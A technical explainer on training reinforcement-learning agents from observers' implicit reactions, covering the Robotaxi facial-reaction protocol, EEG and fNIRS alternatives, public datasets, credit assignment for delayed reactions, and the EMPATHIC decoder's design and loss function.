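The observers in the earlier example frown after 60% of bad events and 20% of good ones, so when half of all events are bad, a frown indicates a bad one with probability 0.75. If one observer in five enjoys watching the taxi crash and has these two frown rates reversed, frowns follow $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 52\%$ of bad events and 28% of good ones across all observers. The probability that a frown indicates a bad event then drops to 0.65. Researchers would see that the decoder is less accurate but would not know why.

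If every observer enjoyed crashes, the decoder would still score well on held-out videos, because those videos would show the same positive reactions to crashes. It would fail only when someone who dislikes crashes used it.

Observers can also want the right outcome but judge the agent's steps differently. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of people watching simulated agents that performed well up to a random moment and badly afterwards. In one version, the robot arm failed by moving smoothly and quickly to the wrong place. Every step of that movement is labeled "suboptimal", but an observer may think the arm is doing fine until they see where it is heading. In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026)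 acknowledge that such labels may not match the participants' own judgment.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) counts errors in recorded conversations with a social robot and a voice assistant, once from the system's perspective and once from the user's. Over almost 16 hours, there were 414 errors from the system's perspective and 224 from the user's. The counts were close when people held a discussion with the social robot, at 85 and 82, but with the voice assistant they were 88 and 27. Labels based on the system's perspective would therefore pair many errors with the faces of people who hadn't noticed any.

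Sometimes a reaction has nothing to do with the agent. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction, describes a woman who looked confused and upset while playing Space Invaders with a computer partner. The game record showed that she had just lost a life for the first time, though her reaction looked like negative feedback on the partner.

### The Robotaxi protocol

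Cui and colleagues dealt with these problems by tying observers' pay to the taxi's reward and giving them no task except watching it. Each point of reward was worth one dollar, so an observer gained $6 when the taxi picked up a passenger and lost $5 when it hit a parked car.

Observers first drove the taxi themselves in a practice session that did not affect their pay. Without this practice, their reactions might have changed in hard-to-model ways as they learned the rules. They then received $12 in poker chips. Before each of the three episodes, they chose a vehicle and paid $4 to lease it. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance, though they didn't know this. The leases used up all $12, so what observers kept depended on what the taxis earned. The researchers added or removed chips after each episode, and at the end observers exchanged their chips for a gift card of the same value.

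A camera filmed each observer in an isolated room. The instructions gave research as the only reason for recording, so observers had little reason to put on expressions to teach the taxi. They still knew that someone would look at their faces, which may have made some of them more restrained. They were debriefed at the end.

The taxi moved on an 8 by 8 grid that held two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. When it drove onto an object, the object disappeared, and another of the same type appeared on a random free square two steps later. Cui and colleagues made three plans for the taxi by swapping the objects' rewards and computing a near-optimal route for each version. In the plan that targeted parked cars, for example, a parked car was worth +6, a passenger −1 and a roadblock −5.

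Between pickups, the taxi had a 10% chance at each step of choosing its target again. One choice in three returned the target it already had, so the chance of an actual change was about 6.7% per step. Over a trip of five steps, the taxi had a 29% chance of changing its target at least once.

This taxi produced plenty of each event to learn from, including crashes, which would have been very rare with a competent taxi. Because the gains and losses roughly cancel out, an observer can expect to lose what they paid for the leases. Many of the reactions may therefore come from people who were already disappointed.

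The 17 observers, mostly computer science students, were between 18 and 28 years old, with an average age of 20. Ten were men and seven were women. Thirteen had studied AI without working in it, and only one wasn't familiar with AI or robotics. People who have taken a course in AI may find an agent's mistakes funny or unsurprising where others would find them alarming. The sample doesn't show whether older people or people from other cultures react the same way. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may work less well for groups that the training data doesn't represent.

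### Untested design choices

Cui and colleagues describe three parts of the protocol as speculative: the sudden changes of plan, the poker chips and the choice of vehicle. They guessed that the chips would make gains and losses feel more real, and that observers would care more about a vehicle they had chosen. They had stronger reasons for the payment, the practice drive and the vague instructions, but did not compare any of these with an alternative either. Their controlled comparisons concern the design of the decoder, so anyone who copies the protocol has to copy all of it or guess which parts matter.

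The museum experiment by Li and colleagues offers some indirect support for raising the stakes, because competition made participants' faces easier to read. But the participants were competing as trainers, and they competed for a place on a leaderboard rather than for pay.

Cui and colleagues also ran a few sessions without pay or practice, when the pandemic forced them to recruit friends and test them at home. The decoder still gave useful results, although they suspect it would have done better if these observers had been paid and had practiced. These sessions don't show whether payment was necessary for training the decoder, because it had been trained on reactions from paid observers. A direct test would pay one group in proportion to the taxi's earnings and another a flat fee, then train a decoder on each group's reactions.

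### Can a person read the reactions?

Before training a model, researchers can check whether a person can infer the reward from the recordings. If someone can, the recordings contain usable information. Cui and colleagues call this a *human proxy test* because a person stands in for the decoder.

Each of the six authors watched part of one episode from each of the 17 observers. They saw the observer's face next to a version of the game in which colored squares replaced the passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. After each episode, they ranked the three colors from most to least rewarding.

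Cui and colleagues scored each ranking with *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Three objects make three pairs, so tau is 1 if all three pairs are ordered correctly, 1/3 if two are, −1/3 if one is and −1 if none are. Random guessing gives 0 on average.

The six authors' mean score was 0.209, which corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best author scored 0.569, or 40 of 51 pairs (p = .004), and the worst scored −0.176, which is below chance. Because one of six people might do well by luck, Cui and colleagues lowered the significance threshold from .05 to .0083. Only the best author met it. No one else would have met the .05 threshold either, though one came close (p = .059).

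The best author's score is good evidence that the videos contain some information about reward. The other scores are harder to interpret because 17 episodes are too few to identify someone who reads faces moderately well. An author had to order roughly 65% of the pairs correctly to reach even the looser significance threshold, so some of the others may well have done slightly better than chance.

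The test also doesn't show that anyone could identify the reward of a single event, since the authors based each ranking on a stretch of video with several events. They weren't typical observers either, because they had designed the game, and the taxi's movements could in principle have given them a small clue. When the taxi was after something else, its plans penalized passing over a passenger least and hitting a parked car most, so it should pass over passengers by accident slightly more often than it hits other objects. The clue was probably weak, because the taxi could usually drive around an object in a step or two. A stricter version would use outsiders and include a control group that saw the game without the faces.

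Even so, the test is worth running because it takes only six people and some video. It gave Cui and colleagues seven gestures to look for: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. A failure would have been less informative, because software might pick up movements that people miss.

### Face, EEG or fNIRS

Researchers must also choose which signal to record. Besides the face and head, the main options are EEG, recorded with electrodes on the scalp, and fNIRS (*functional near-infrared spectroscopy*), which tracks blood oxygen in the outer brain.

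| Signal | Delay after the event | Equipment | Can the observer fake or suppress it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | Up to about 4 seconds, but some reactions come before the event | A camera | Yes |
| EEG | A fraction of a second | A cap with electrodes, often 32 or 64 | Hardly, though it depends on what they expect |
| fNIRS | 5 to 7 seconds | A headband that shines infrared light into the forehead | Probably not directly, though boredom may weaken it |

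Cameras are cheap enough for experiments over the internet, but the recordings are often poor. For *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), Bremers, Parreira and colleagues recruited 109 people who used their own webcams, but had to exclude 55 because they watched too few videos or had problems such as bad lighting. *Why the face?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a camera worn around the neck. That experiment lost 5 of its 30 participants, some because large earrings shook and spoiled the picture.

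People can also easily control their facial expressions. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a system adapts to their reactions could change their behavior to manipulate it. Researchers can prevent this during data collection by hiding the study's purpose, but a person who uses the finished decoder will normally know what it does.

Error-related potentials are much harder to fake. Kim, Shin and Lee write in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) that the brain produces them automatically and involuntarily. But they aren't always easy to detect. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy reviewed 13 studies in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026) and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%.

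An involuntary reaction can reflect an observer's wrong prediction rather than the reward. The review *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng in which participants guessed whether a robot would turn its head left, right or up. The researchers looked for error-related potentials when the robot turned a different way. No direction was better than another, so the signal could only reflect a wrong guess. In a training task, such a signal would match the reward labels only to the extent that observers expect the agent to do well.

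This dependence on expectation also affects task design. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* used 80 correct robot actions and only 10 wrong ones in each set of EEG training data, presumably because frequent errors would stop being unexpected. Four sets per person gave 40 examples of an error for each scenario. In Robotaxi, by contrast, about two in three events are bad.

The main problem with fNIRS is that its signal is slow. If the taxi picks up a passenger and hits a car three seconds later, the two blood-oxygen responses will overlap. Santaniello and colleagues gave all the steps after a failure the same kind of label, which suits a slow signal better than separate labels for single events. Participants described watching two of the three simulated tasks as "boring", and the researchers suspect that this made the signal harder to decode. Movement disrupts the fNIRS headband's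 signal less than it disrupts EEG. In their 2026 paper, Santaniello and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

I would start with faces for most training tasks, because you can record far more people with a camera than with EEG. EEG makes more sense when errors are rare and begin at a clear moment, or when the observers can't move their faces.

### Public datasets

Researchers who can't run their own experiment can use existing recordings, but few of these include rewards. Two that do are the Robotaxi videos and the fNIRS recordings by Santaniello and colleagues. The fNIRS recordings include the state, action and reward at every step, along with several measures of how good the action was, so other researchers can compute statistics that the original experiment didn't use.

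| Source | People | What they reacted to | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 17 | A taxi that earned or lost them money | Reward |
| Santaniello and colleagues | 25 | Agents in three simulated tasks | Reward and optimality |
| REACT, game | 72 | A robot teammate in Space Invaders | Players' own feedback |
| REACT, photography | 40 | A robot photographer | Participants' ratings of its actions |
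| BAD | 54 | Videos of failures and successes | Failure or control, plus viewers' ratings |
| Bad Idea | 29 | Videos cut off before the outcome | The outcome viewers predicted |
| RFM-HRI | 41 | A robotic supply cart | Type of failure and reported emotions |
| *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* | 42 | A social robot or voice assistant | Errors |

*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels from the participants instead of a reward function. This avoids the problem of an observer who disagrees with the designers, but it again depends on explicit feedback. In the game, participants rated their robot teammate by pressing keys while playing, and Candon told AIhub that they didn't give much feedback because they were concentrating on the game.

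REACT also contains evidence that reactions fade. In the Space Invaders games, players' faces moved more when the robot came over to help in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The robot also behaved differently in the last two games, coming over only once, after finishing its own side. But facial movement had already declined between its first visit in game three and its last in game four, when its strategy was the same. Reactions also declined slightly in the photography sessions. A long recording session may therefore add less training data than its length suggests, because the reactions weaken while the reward labels stay the same.

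Most of the other datasets mark only errors. For BAD, Bremers and colleagues collected 2,452 reactions to 46 short videos, of which 40 showed a person or robot failing and 6 showed a success. The viewers had no stake in the outcome. Some laughed at failures, others looked worried, and a few never reacted. After each video, viewers rated whether it had unfolded as expected and whether the task had succeeded. These ratings may be the most useful part of the dataset for reward decoding, because researchers could use them to separate surprise from success, which they can't do with the Robotaxi videos.

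Bremers and colleagues trained a network that recognized reactions to failure with at least 90% precision, but the training and test data came from the same people. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), Parreira, Spitale and colleagues released videos of 45 of the participants and tested a related network on people who were not in its training data. It scored 0.502, barely better than chance, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to failures and successes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the labels and scoring differed, but the drop suggests that a network can do well by learning what particular people look like in particular recordings.

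The same release includes Bad Idea, whose labels record what each viewer thought would happen next. A decoder of prediction error needs this kind of information. The first results are weak here too, as the network scored 0.564 on people it wasn't trained on, where guessing gives 0.5. The data agreement also limits both sets of videos to the purposes of the challenge, so other projects can't simply train on them.

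Some datasets show people dealing with a robot's errors in person. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a robotic cart helped people find medical supplies while hidden operators made it fail in four ways. As the failures continued, people reported less confusion and more frustration, so a decoder trained on first failures might miss later ones, even though the label is the same. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) adds labels for a user's awkwardness, and *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) uses 240 videos of 40 people talking to a robot that misunderstands them.

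Kim and colleagues used a public EEG dataset of 12 people watching a robot make mistakes. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (Kueper, Chari and colleagues, 2024) provides recordings of people wearing a powered arm or leg support that introduced errors into their movements. Both datasets have error labels but no reward.

A decoder trained only on error labels could warn an agent that something had gone wrong, but it could not rank two successes or tell a roadblock from a parked car. The recordings may be more useful for pretraining. A network could first learn to recognize facial movements from many people, then learn what those movements indicate about reward from a smaller set such as Robotaxi.

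## Matching a delayed reaction to its event

A video shows when an observer frowned, but not which event caused the frown. Suppose an observer frowns at 10.0 seconds. The taxi hit a parked car at 8.2 seconds, picked up a passenger at 9.2 and is now heading for a roadblock. The frown could be a late response to the crash or an early one to the roadblock. If the training data pair it with the passenger pickup, the decoder is trained to associate that frown with a reward of +6.

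Researchers call the matching of reactions to events *credit assignment*. It is easy when the agent acts slowly. Knox and Stone judged, from their own experience and from studies of response times, that a trainer can respond to each step when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. Researchers can slow down a simulation, though this may change the nature of the task, but they can't slow down a helicopter in flight.

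People who give feedback by pressing buttons also respond late, and two of the main solutions, delay densities and eligibility traces, come from research on button presses. Both work backward from the feedback to its cause, while EMPATHIC uses a reaction window to work forward from an event to the reaction.

### Delay densities

TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over recent steps, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each of them. The designer has to assume a *delay density* $p$, a probability distribution over the time between an event and the feedback on it. If a step began $\tau_2$ seconds before the feedback and ended $\tau_1$ seconds before it, a trainer responding to that step had a delay between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The step's share of the credit, $w$, is the probability of a delay in that range. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*,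 a version of TAMER for neural networks, compute this share as an integral:

$$w = \int_{\tau_1}^{\tau_2} p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

If every delay between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds is equally likely, the density is 0.5 per second over this range. Suppose also that each step lasts 0.5 seconds. For the frown at 10.0 seconds, the step from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds corresponds to delays of 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, so its share is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The next three steps, up to 9.5 seconds, also get 0.25 each, and all other steps get nothing.

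The shares change if some delays are more likely than others. The triangular density in the table rises linearly from 0 at 0.5 seconds to a peak at 1.5 seconds, then falls linearly to 0 at 2.5 seconds. The last column uses a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28, which Knox and Stone suggested for TAMER. It peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a long tail.

| Step | Delay | Uniform | Triangular | Gamma |
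|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5–8.0 s (nothing) | 2.0–2.5 s | 25% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 8.0–8.5 s (parked car) | 1.5–2.0 s | 25% | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| 8.5–9.0 s (nothing) | 1.0–1.5 s | 25% | 37.5% | 9.9% |
| 9.0–9.5 s (passenger) | 0.5–1.0 s | 25% | 12.5% | 33.9% |
| 9.5–10.0 s (nothing) | 0–0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |

The uniform density gives the crash and the pickup equal credit. The triangular density gives the crash three times as much credit as the pickup, while the gamma density gives the pickup about 14 times as much as the crash. A narrow density therefore helps only if it matches the actual reaction delays.

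The right density for response delays depends on what people have to do before they can respond. Knox and Stone reproduce results by William Hockley, who had people search for items either in a display or in memory. With more items to search, responses in the visual task shifted later as a whole, while in the memory task most of the increase in average response time came from a longer tail of slow responses.

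Warnell and colleagues ran into this problem with the Atari game *Bowling*. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes with a delay density that was uniform from 0.2 or 0.28 seconds (both figures appear in the paper) to 4 seconds. Eight training sessions used the gamma density instead, and those agents learned less well. The likely reason is that trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin. The uniform density puts a little over half of the credit in that range. The gamma density puts less than 1% there, so nearly all the credit went to moments when the ball was already rolling. The comparison was small and covered only one game, but the explanation is convincing because the two densities differ so much between 2 and 4 seconds.

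A broad density also has a drawback, because it spreads feedback over many irrelevant steps. *Bowling* ran at about 20 steps per second, so each piece of feedback covered about 75 steps, of which perhaps one or two had made a difference. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so each step received credit or blame from about three signals.

TAMER and Deep TAMER use the shares differently. For feedback $h$, TAMER minimizes a single error for the whole group of recent steps, while Deep TAMER minimizes a separate error for each step:

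$$\text{TAMER: } \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h - \sum_j w_j \hat{H}(s_j,a_j)\Big)^2 \qquad \text{Deep TAMER: } w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Suppose the trainer gives −1 and four steps share it equally, one of which is a crash. TAMER trains only the average of the four predictions towards −1, so it could learn −4 for the crash and 0 for the others. Deep TAMER trains each of the four predictions towards −1. Its prediction for a harmless move can still end up near 0 if the move also happens shortly before positive feedback, because the positive and negative targets then average out.

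If the trainer only disapproved, Deep TAMER would learn that harmless moves just before a crash are as bad as the crash, because it doesn't treat silence as feedback. A signal that marks only errors, such as an error-related potential, would cause the same problem unless the agent also treated the signal's absence as evidence. Warnell and colleagues expect that calculating a separate prediction error for each step better reflects what trainers mean, but their two systems also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether this is true.

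Arakawa and colleagues deliberately gave DQN-TAMER the wrong delay density. Their simulated observers responded after 0, 1 or 2 steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but the density gave all three delays equal probability. DQN-TAMER still outperformed the other methods they tested. They also tested an agent that added each piece of feedback to the reward of whatever step it arrived on. Without delays, this agent did better than one that received no feedback, but with delays the advantage disappeared. In 70% of cases, praise for a step towards the goal would have arrived on a later step, which might have led away from the goal.

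This was a mild test of a wrong delay density, because DQN-TAMER correctly assumed that no delay exceeded two steps. In *Bowling*, by contrast, the gamma density gave almost no probability to the delays that mattered.

### Eligibility traces

COACH keeps a running record of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*, and applies new feedback to the whole record at once. At every step, the trace $e$ fades by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and COACH adds the action from $d$ steps ago:

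$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The fraction is the one in COACH's basic update, so positive feedback $f$ makes all the actions in the trace more likely, especially the most recent ones. The delay of $d$ steps allows for reaction time, since a trainer can't yet be responding to anything that happened less than $d$ steps ago.

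For the frown at 10.0 seconds, suppose that COACH skips the last half-second step and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. The step from 9.0 to 9.5 seconds gets a weight of 1, and the three steps before it get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Earlier steps get even less, but their weight never reaches 0. Because the weights shrink with each step, COACH doesn't have to store when each action happened.

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6 steps, which skips the last 0.198 seconds, and used two traces. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an action loses half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, this takes almost four minutes. Every behavior took less than two minutes to train, and even an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight in this trace.

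The trainer chose the trace by pressing different buttons, with +1 and −1 using the short trace and +4 using the long one. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it +4. This reinforced the whole sequence of turning to the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The same training failed with TAMER, whose density covered delays of only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

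Because an observer who frowns doesn't choose how far back the frown should count, a designer would have to fix $\lambda$ in advance or estimate it from the reaction. The choice matters because the weights in a trace add up to as much as $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 for the short trace and 10,000 for the long one. A misread frown would therefore have a much larger effect with the long trace and could make many sensible actions less likely.

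The shape of the trace also fits quick button presses better than slower reactions. For any $\lambda$, the trace gives the most weight to the action exactly $d$ steps ago. If facial reactions typically take 1.5 seconds, $d$ would have to be about 45 steps for this robot, and the trace would then miss the cause of any faster reaction.

### How long faces take

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay of deliberate feedback at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The facial reactions in the Robotaxi videos were slower. Two members of Cui and colleagues' team marked when gestures began, without seeing the game, and the team compared those moments with the times of nearby pickups and crashes. Bad events were most common about 1.47 seconds before a frown began, and good events about 1.47 seconds before a nod. TAMER's gamma density would give only about 3% of the credit to events that far back or further.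 The triangular density in the worked example, which peaks at 1.5 seconds, would suit these frowns much better.

Across all gestures, reactions clustered between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early end of this range is hard to interpret because some reactions that seem to anticipate an event may be late reactions to an earlier one. If the taxi hits a car, the observer frowns 1.5 seconds later, and the taxi picks up a passenger one second after that, the frown counts as both a late reaction to the crash and an early reaction to the pickup. Researchers could check for this by repeating the count using only events with no others close in time. The marked times also depend on when the person labeling a gesture could first see it, and small muscle movements may have begun sooner.

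### A window that starts at the event

For each event, EMPATHIC's decoder receives a *reaction window*, a stretch of the observer's recorded reactions, and learns from examples which parts of it matter, rather than assuming a delay. Cui and colleagues first merge several consecutive video frames into one *aggregated frame*. If the event happens during aggregated frame $T$, the window runs from frame $T-k$ to frame $T+\ell$.

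They chose $k$ and $\ell$ by random search, training networks with many random combinations of settings and keeping the combination with the lowest average error on data held back from training. They used the timing data to limit the search, so no window could start more than 2.8 seconds before an event or end more than 3.6 seconds after it. The best combination had $k = 0$ and $\ell = 12$, so the window contains the frame of the event and the 12 frames after it.

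A learned window is more flexible than a delay density, which uses the same curve for all reactions. The network has separate weights for every facial measurement in every frame, so in principle it can learn that frowns come later than raised eyebrows. But this flexibility requires more data, because each extra frame adds 89 numbers to the input (35 about facial muscles and 54 about head movement). With 13 frames, the input has 1,157 numbers, and the examples came from only 17 people. Longer windows may have done worse in the search partly because the network had too little data to learn to use them.

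The window also delays every prediction by a fixed amount. Even if the observer frowns immediately, the decoder can't rate the event until the last of the 12 frames has arrived. An agent that is gradually learning which objects are good or bad can tolerate this delay, as long as it keeps track of which event each rating belongs to. A robot that should stop before it does more damage needs the rating sooner. A shorter window would reduce the delay, but it would miss slow reactions.

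Close events remain a problem. If a crash and a pickup are one second apart, the crash's window will include much of the reaction to the pickup. The network can learn to give more weight to the frames where reactions to the first event usually appear, but it has no way to tell which event a particular nod was about. (The window has another limitation on the robotic sorting task, where a single action such as picking up and placing an object lasts longer than the window does.)

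### Reactions that come early

With $k = 0$, the decoder cannot use a grimace made two seconds before a crash to recognize the crash, but the grimace can still enter the training data with the wrong label. If the taxi picked up a passenger three seconds before the crash, the grimace falls inside the time window for the pickup and is labeled +6.

The decoder may still pick up some head movement from before the window starts, because it detects nods and shakes from the last 50 frames of head position. If these are frames of the original 30-frame-per-second video, they reach back about 1.7 seconds.

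The search yielded $k = 0$ because earlier frames did not improve this network on this small dataset. Early reactions may still contain information about reward.

Whether a reaction is early also depends on which event it is matched to. An observer who winces as the taxi turns towards a parked car reacts before the crash but after the turn begins. If the labels are rewards, the wince seems mistimed, because the turn itself earns 0. Labels based on advantage or the temporal difference error fit the wince's timing, since both can already be negative at the turn. They would also be more useful to the agent because they identify the decision that led to the crash. The best window therefore depends on which statistic the decoder predicts.

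In Robotaxi, the taxi's random changes of plan probably provoked many reactions of this kind. An observer can see such a change as soon as the taxi turns, but the reward label comes only when the taxi reaches an object. If the trip is long, the strongest reaction may be over before the window starts.

Delay densities and eligibility traces do not account for anticipation, because neither credits an action that comes after the feedback. A designer could extend a density to negative delays, for example from −2.8 to 3.6 seconds. The agent would then have to keep each reaction for 2.8 seconds to see what happened next.

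The Bad Idea recordings isolate anticipation, because viewers never saw the outcome. The first results on new viewers were weak. They come from a single network, but they suggest that anticipation is harder to read from unfamiliar faces than gesture timing might imply.

### Time-aliasing

Cui and colleagues suspect that *time-aliasing* was the main reason they could not decode optimality, advantage and other statistics that need a label at every step. Suppose the taxi takes a step every 0.5 seconds and the reaction window lasts 3.5 seconds. The windows for two neighboring steps then share 3 seconds of video, or 86% of their length. If the taxi makes an optimal move and then a poor one, the optimality labels are 1 and 0, although the two windows look almost the same.

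The network can either predict about 0.5 for both steps, which amounts to ignoring the face, or memorize accidental differences between the two windows, such as a blink at the edge of one. Memorizing would explain why all six networks overfitted, but a large network with little data can also overfit without time-aliasing.

The reward decoder mostly avoids time-aliasing because Cui and colleagues trained it only on steps with a nonzero reward. Most steps in Robotaxi earn 0, so there is often a gap between the steps used for training. If a crash and a pickup are 4 seconds apart, their 3.5-second windows share no video. If they are one second apart, the windows overlap by 71% but have the labels −5 and +6.

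Because the zero-reward steps are left out, the decoder never trains on an uneventful moment. It learns only to tell good events from bad ones, so it needs another source for the time of each event. This is easy in Robotaxi, where the taxi's software detects when it has driven onto an object, but many tasks have no such marker.

Dense labels cause less trouble if they change little within a window. Researchers could, for instance, train a decoder to predict the average advantage over the last few seconds instead of the advantage of a single step. Neighboring windows would then have similar labels, but the agent would know less precisely which action was good or bad. Cui and colleagues leave finding a remedy to future research.

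### Fast and slow brain signals

Error-related potentials are easier to match to events if the error begins at a clear moment. They are *time-locked*, meaning that they follow the error by nearly the same fraction of a second each time, although this delay can vary between tasks. Researchers can therefore extract the same short window of EEG after every event. Responses to events a second apart interfere with each other much less than they do in a facial recording.

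Many errors don't have a clear beginning. When a robot arm drifts towards the wrong object, the observer's brain responds once the observer notices, which may take half a second for one person and two seconds for another. If researchers extract a segment of the recording based on when the robot's plan went wrong, the response will appear at a different point in each segment, or outside it altogether.

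Asynchronous detection does not need a known starting point. A classifier scans the EEG continuously and reports an error whenever it finds the characteristic response. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) applies this approach, with a generic classifier, to people with spinal cord injuries. It builds on earlier research into "event-less" errors and errors that unfold gradually, including errors in the continuous movement of an artificial arm.

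The main difficulty with asynchronous detection is that the classifier has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly reports an error in 1% of the pieces of EEG it examines. If a task has ten events per minute and the classifier examines only those, it will raise a false alarm about once every ten minutes. If it checks ten times per second instead, it will raise about six per minute, though these would tend to come in clusters because neighboring pieces overlap. A designer can require stronger evidence before the classifier reports an error, but it will then miss more real ones. Asynchronous detection also identifies only when the observer noticed the error. The agent still has to work out which earlier action caused it, so it may still need a delay density.

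With fNIRS, the delay is 5 to 7 seconds. Santaniello and colleagues divided their recordings into overlapping windows, usually 5 to 7 seconds long, starting every 1 to 2 seconds. They gave each window the label that applied at its end. When 6-second windows start 1.5 seconds apart, neighboring windows share 75% of their data. Time-aliasing is still limited here because all the steps after a failure have the same kind of label.

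Windows that end just after a failure begins are still a problem. A 6-second window that ends one second after the robot arm goes wrong is labeled "suboptimal", but five of its six seconds come from before the failure, and the blood-oxygen response to the failure has barely begun. If the failure lasts 30 seconds, such windows make up a small part of the data. But if the episode ends after 3 seconds, most of the response arrives during the next episode, when the agent may be performing well again.

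A window that started at the failure and included the peak of the response would match the labels better, but it would also make the agent wait longer. At two steps per second, the agent would take 10 to 14 more steps before the response to the first step peaked.

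## Training the decoder and testing it on its own task

Once every event has a reaction window and a label, the decoder can be trained by ordinary supervised learning, though with little data. Cui and colleagues had 51 episodes of 200 steps each and trained only on the steps with a reward, so they used existing software to measure faces.

### Measuring faces and head movements

OpenFace 2.0, a toolkit for analyzing faces in video, processes each of the camera's 30 frames per second. It estimates whether each of 18 *facial action units* is active and, for 17 of them, how strongly. Action units are movements of particular muscles, such as lowering the eyebrows or raising the corners of the mouth. These estimates are the 35 facial numbers in the decoder's input. OpenFace also estimates the head's position and rotation, with three numbers for each.

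The raw head position depends on where the camera is and how the observer sits, which are unrelated to reward. Cui and colleagues subtract a running average of the head measurements from those in each new frame, which leaves only recent movement.

A single frame can't show a nod, so the system applies a *Fourier transform* to the last 50 frames. The transform breaks a changing signal into regular oscillations and measures the strength of each. Fifty frames last 1.67 seconds, so the transform can distinguish frequencies that are 0.6 cycles per second apart. An observer who nods three times in that period produces a strong component at 1.8 cycles per second in the head's up-and-down angle. Shaking the head at the same speed produces that component in the left-to-right angle instead.

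The system then merges neighboring frames by *max pooling*, which keeps the highest value of each measurement. If the strength of a frown over five frames is 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0, max pooling gives 3, while averaging would give 0.6. Max pooling therefore preserves brief movements, which is useful because, as Cui and colleagues point out, many natural reactions involve tiny muscle movements that last less than half a second. It also preserves errors that OpenFace makes in a single frame.

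### From measurements to three rewards

A reaction window contains 13 pooled frames, which together hold 455 facial numbers and 702 head numbers. One linear encoder reduces the facial numbers to 64, and another reduces the head numbers to 32, each by computing weighted sums of its inputs. The network joins the two reduced sets and passes them through four hidden layers of 128, 128, 64 and 8 units. It has one output for each reward (+6, −1 and −5) and converts the three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

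The encoders receive all 13 frames as one long list. Pramanick and Rossi (2024) note in *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* that this design has no explicit model of time. The network has to learn from examples that a frown in the fifth frame and a frown in the sixth are much the same reaction.

Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 107,000 adjustable weights, ten times the number of steps in all the episodes. To keep it from memorizing the training data, Cui and colleagues used *dropout*, randomly disabling about 63% of the hidden units in each round of training. They also kept the version of the network with the lowest error on separate data, since further training usually makes a model trained on little data worse.

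### The loss function

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. EMPATHIC's loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,y \cdot \log(\mathrm{softmax}(z)) \;-\; \lambda_1\, y_{bin} \cdot \log(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{bin})) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \lVert a - o \rVert_2$$

In the class term, $z$ contains the network's three raw outputs, softmax converts them into probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct reward and 0 for the other two. The term therefore equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct reward. It treats the three rewards as unrelated categories, so it penalizes mistaking a parked car for a roadblock no more than mistaking it for a passenger.

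The good-or-bad term adds a penalty for getting the sign wrong. It merges −1 and −5 into one "bad" class and scores the two-way prediction $z_{bin}$, with a weight $\lambda_1$ of 2. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car. One network gives probabilities of 0.3 to −5, 0.6 to −1 and 0.1 to +6, while another gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The class term is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ for both. The first network gives a total of 0.9 to the two bad rewards and the second gives 0.4, so the good-or-bad term is $2 \times (-\ln 0.9) = 0.21$ for the first and $2 \times (-\ln 0.4) = 1.83$ for the second.

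This restores only part of the order, because mistaking a passenger for a roadblock still carries the same penalty as mistaking one for a parked car, although the second error is four points larger.

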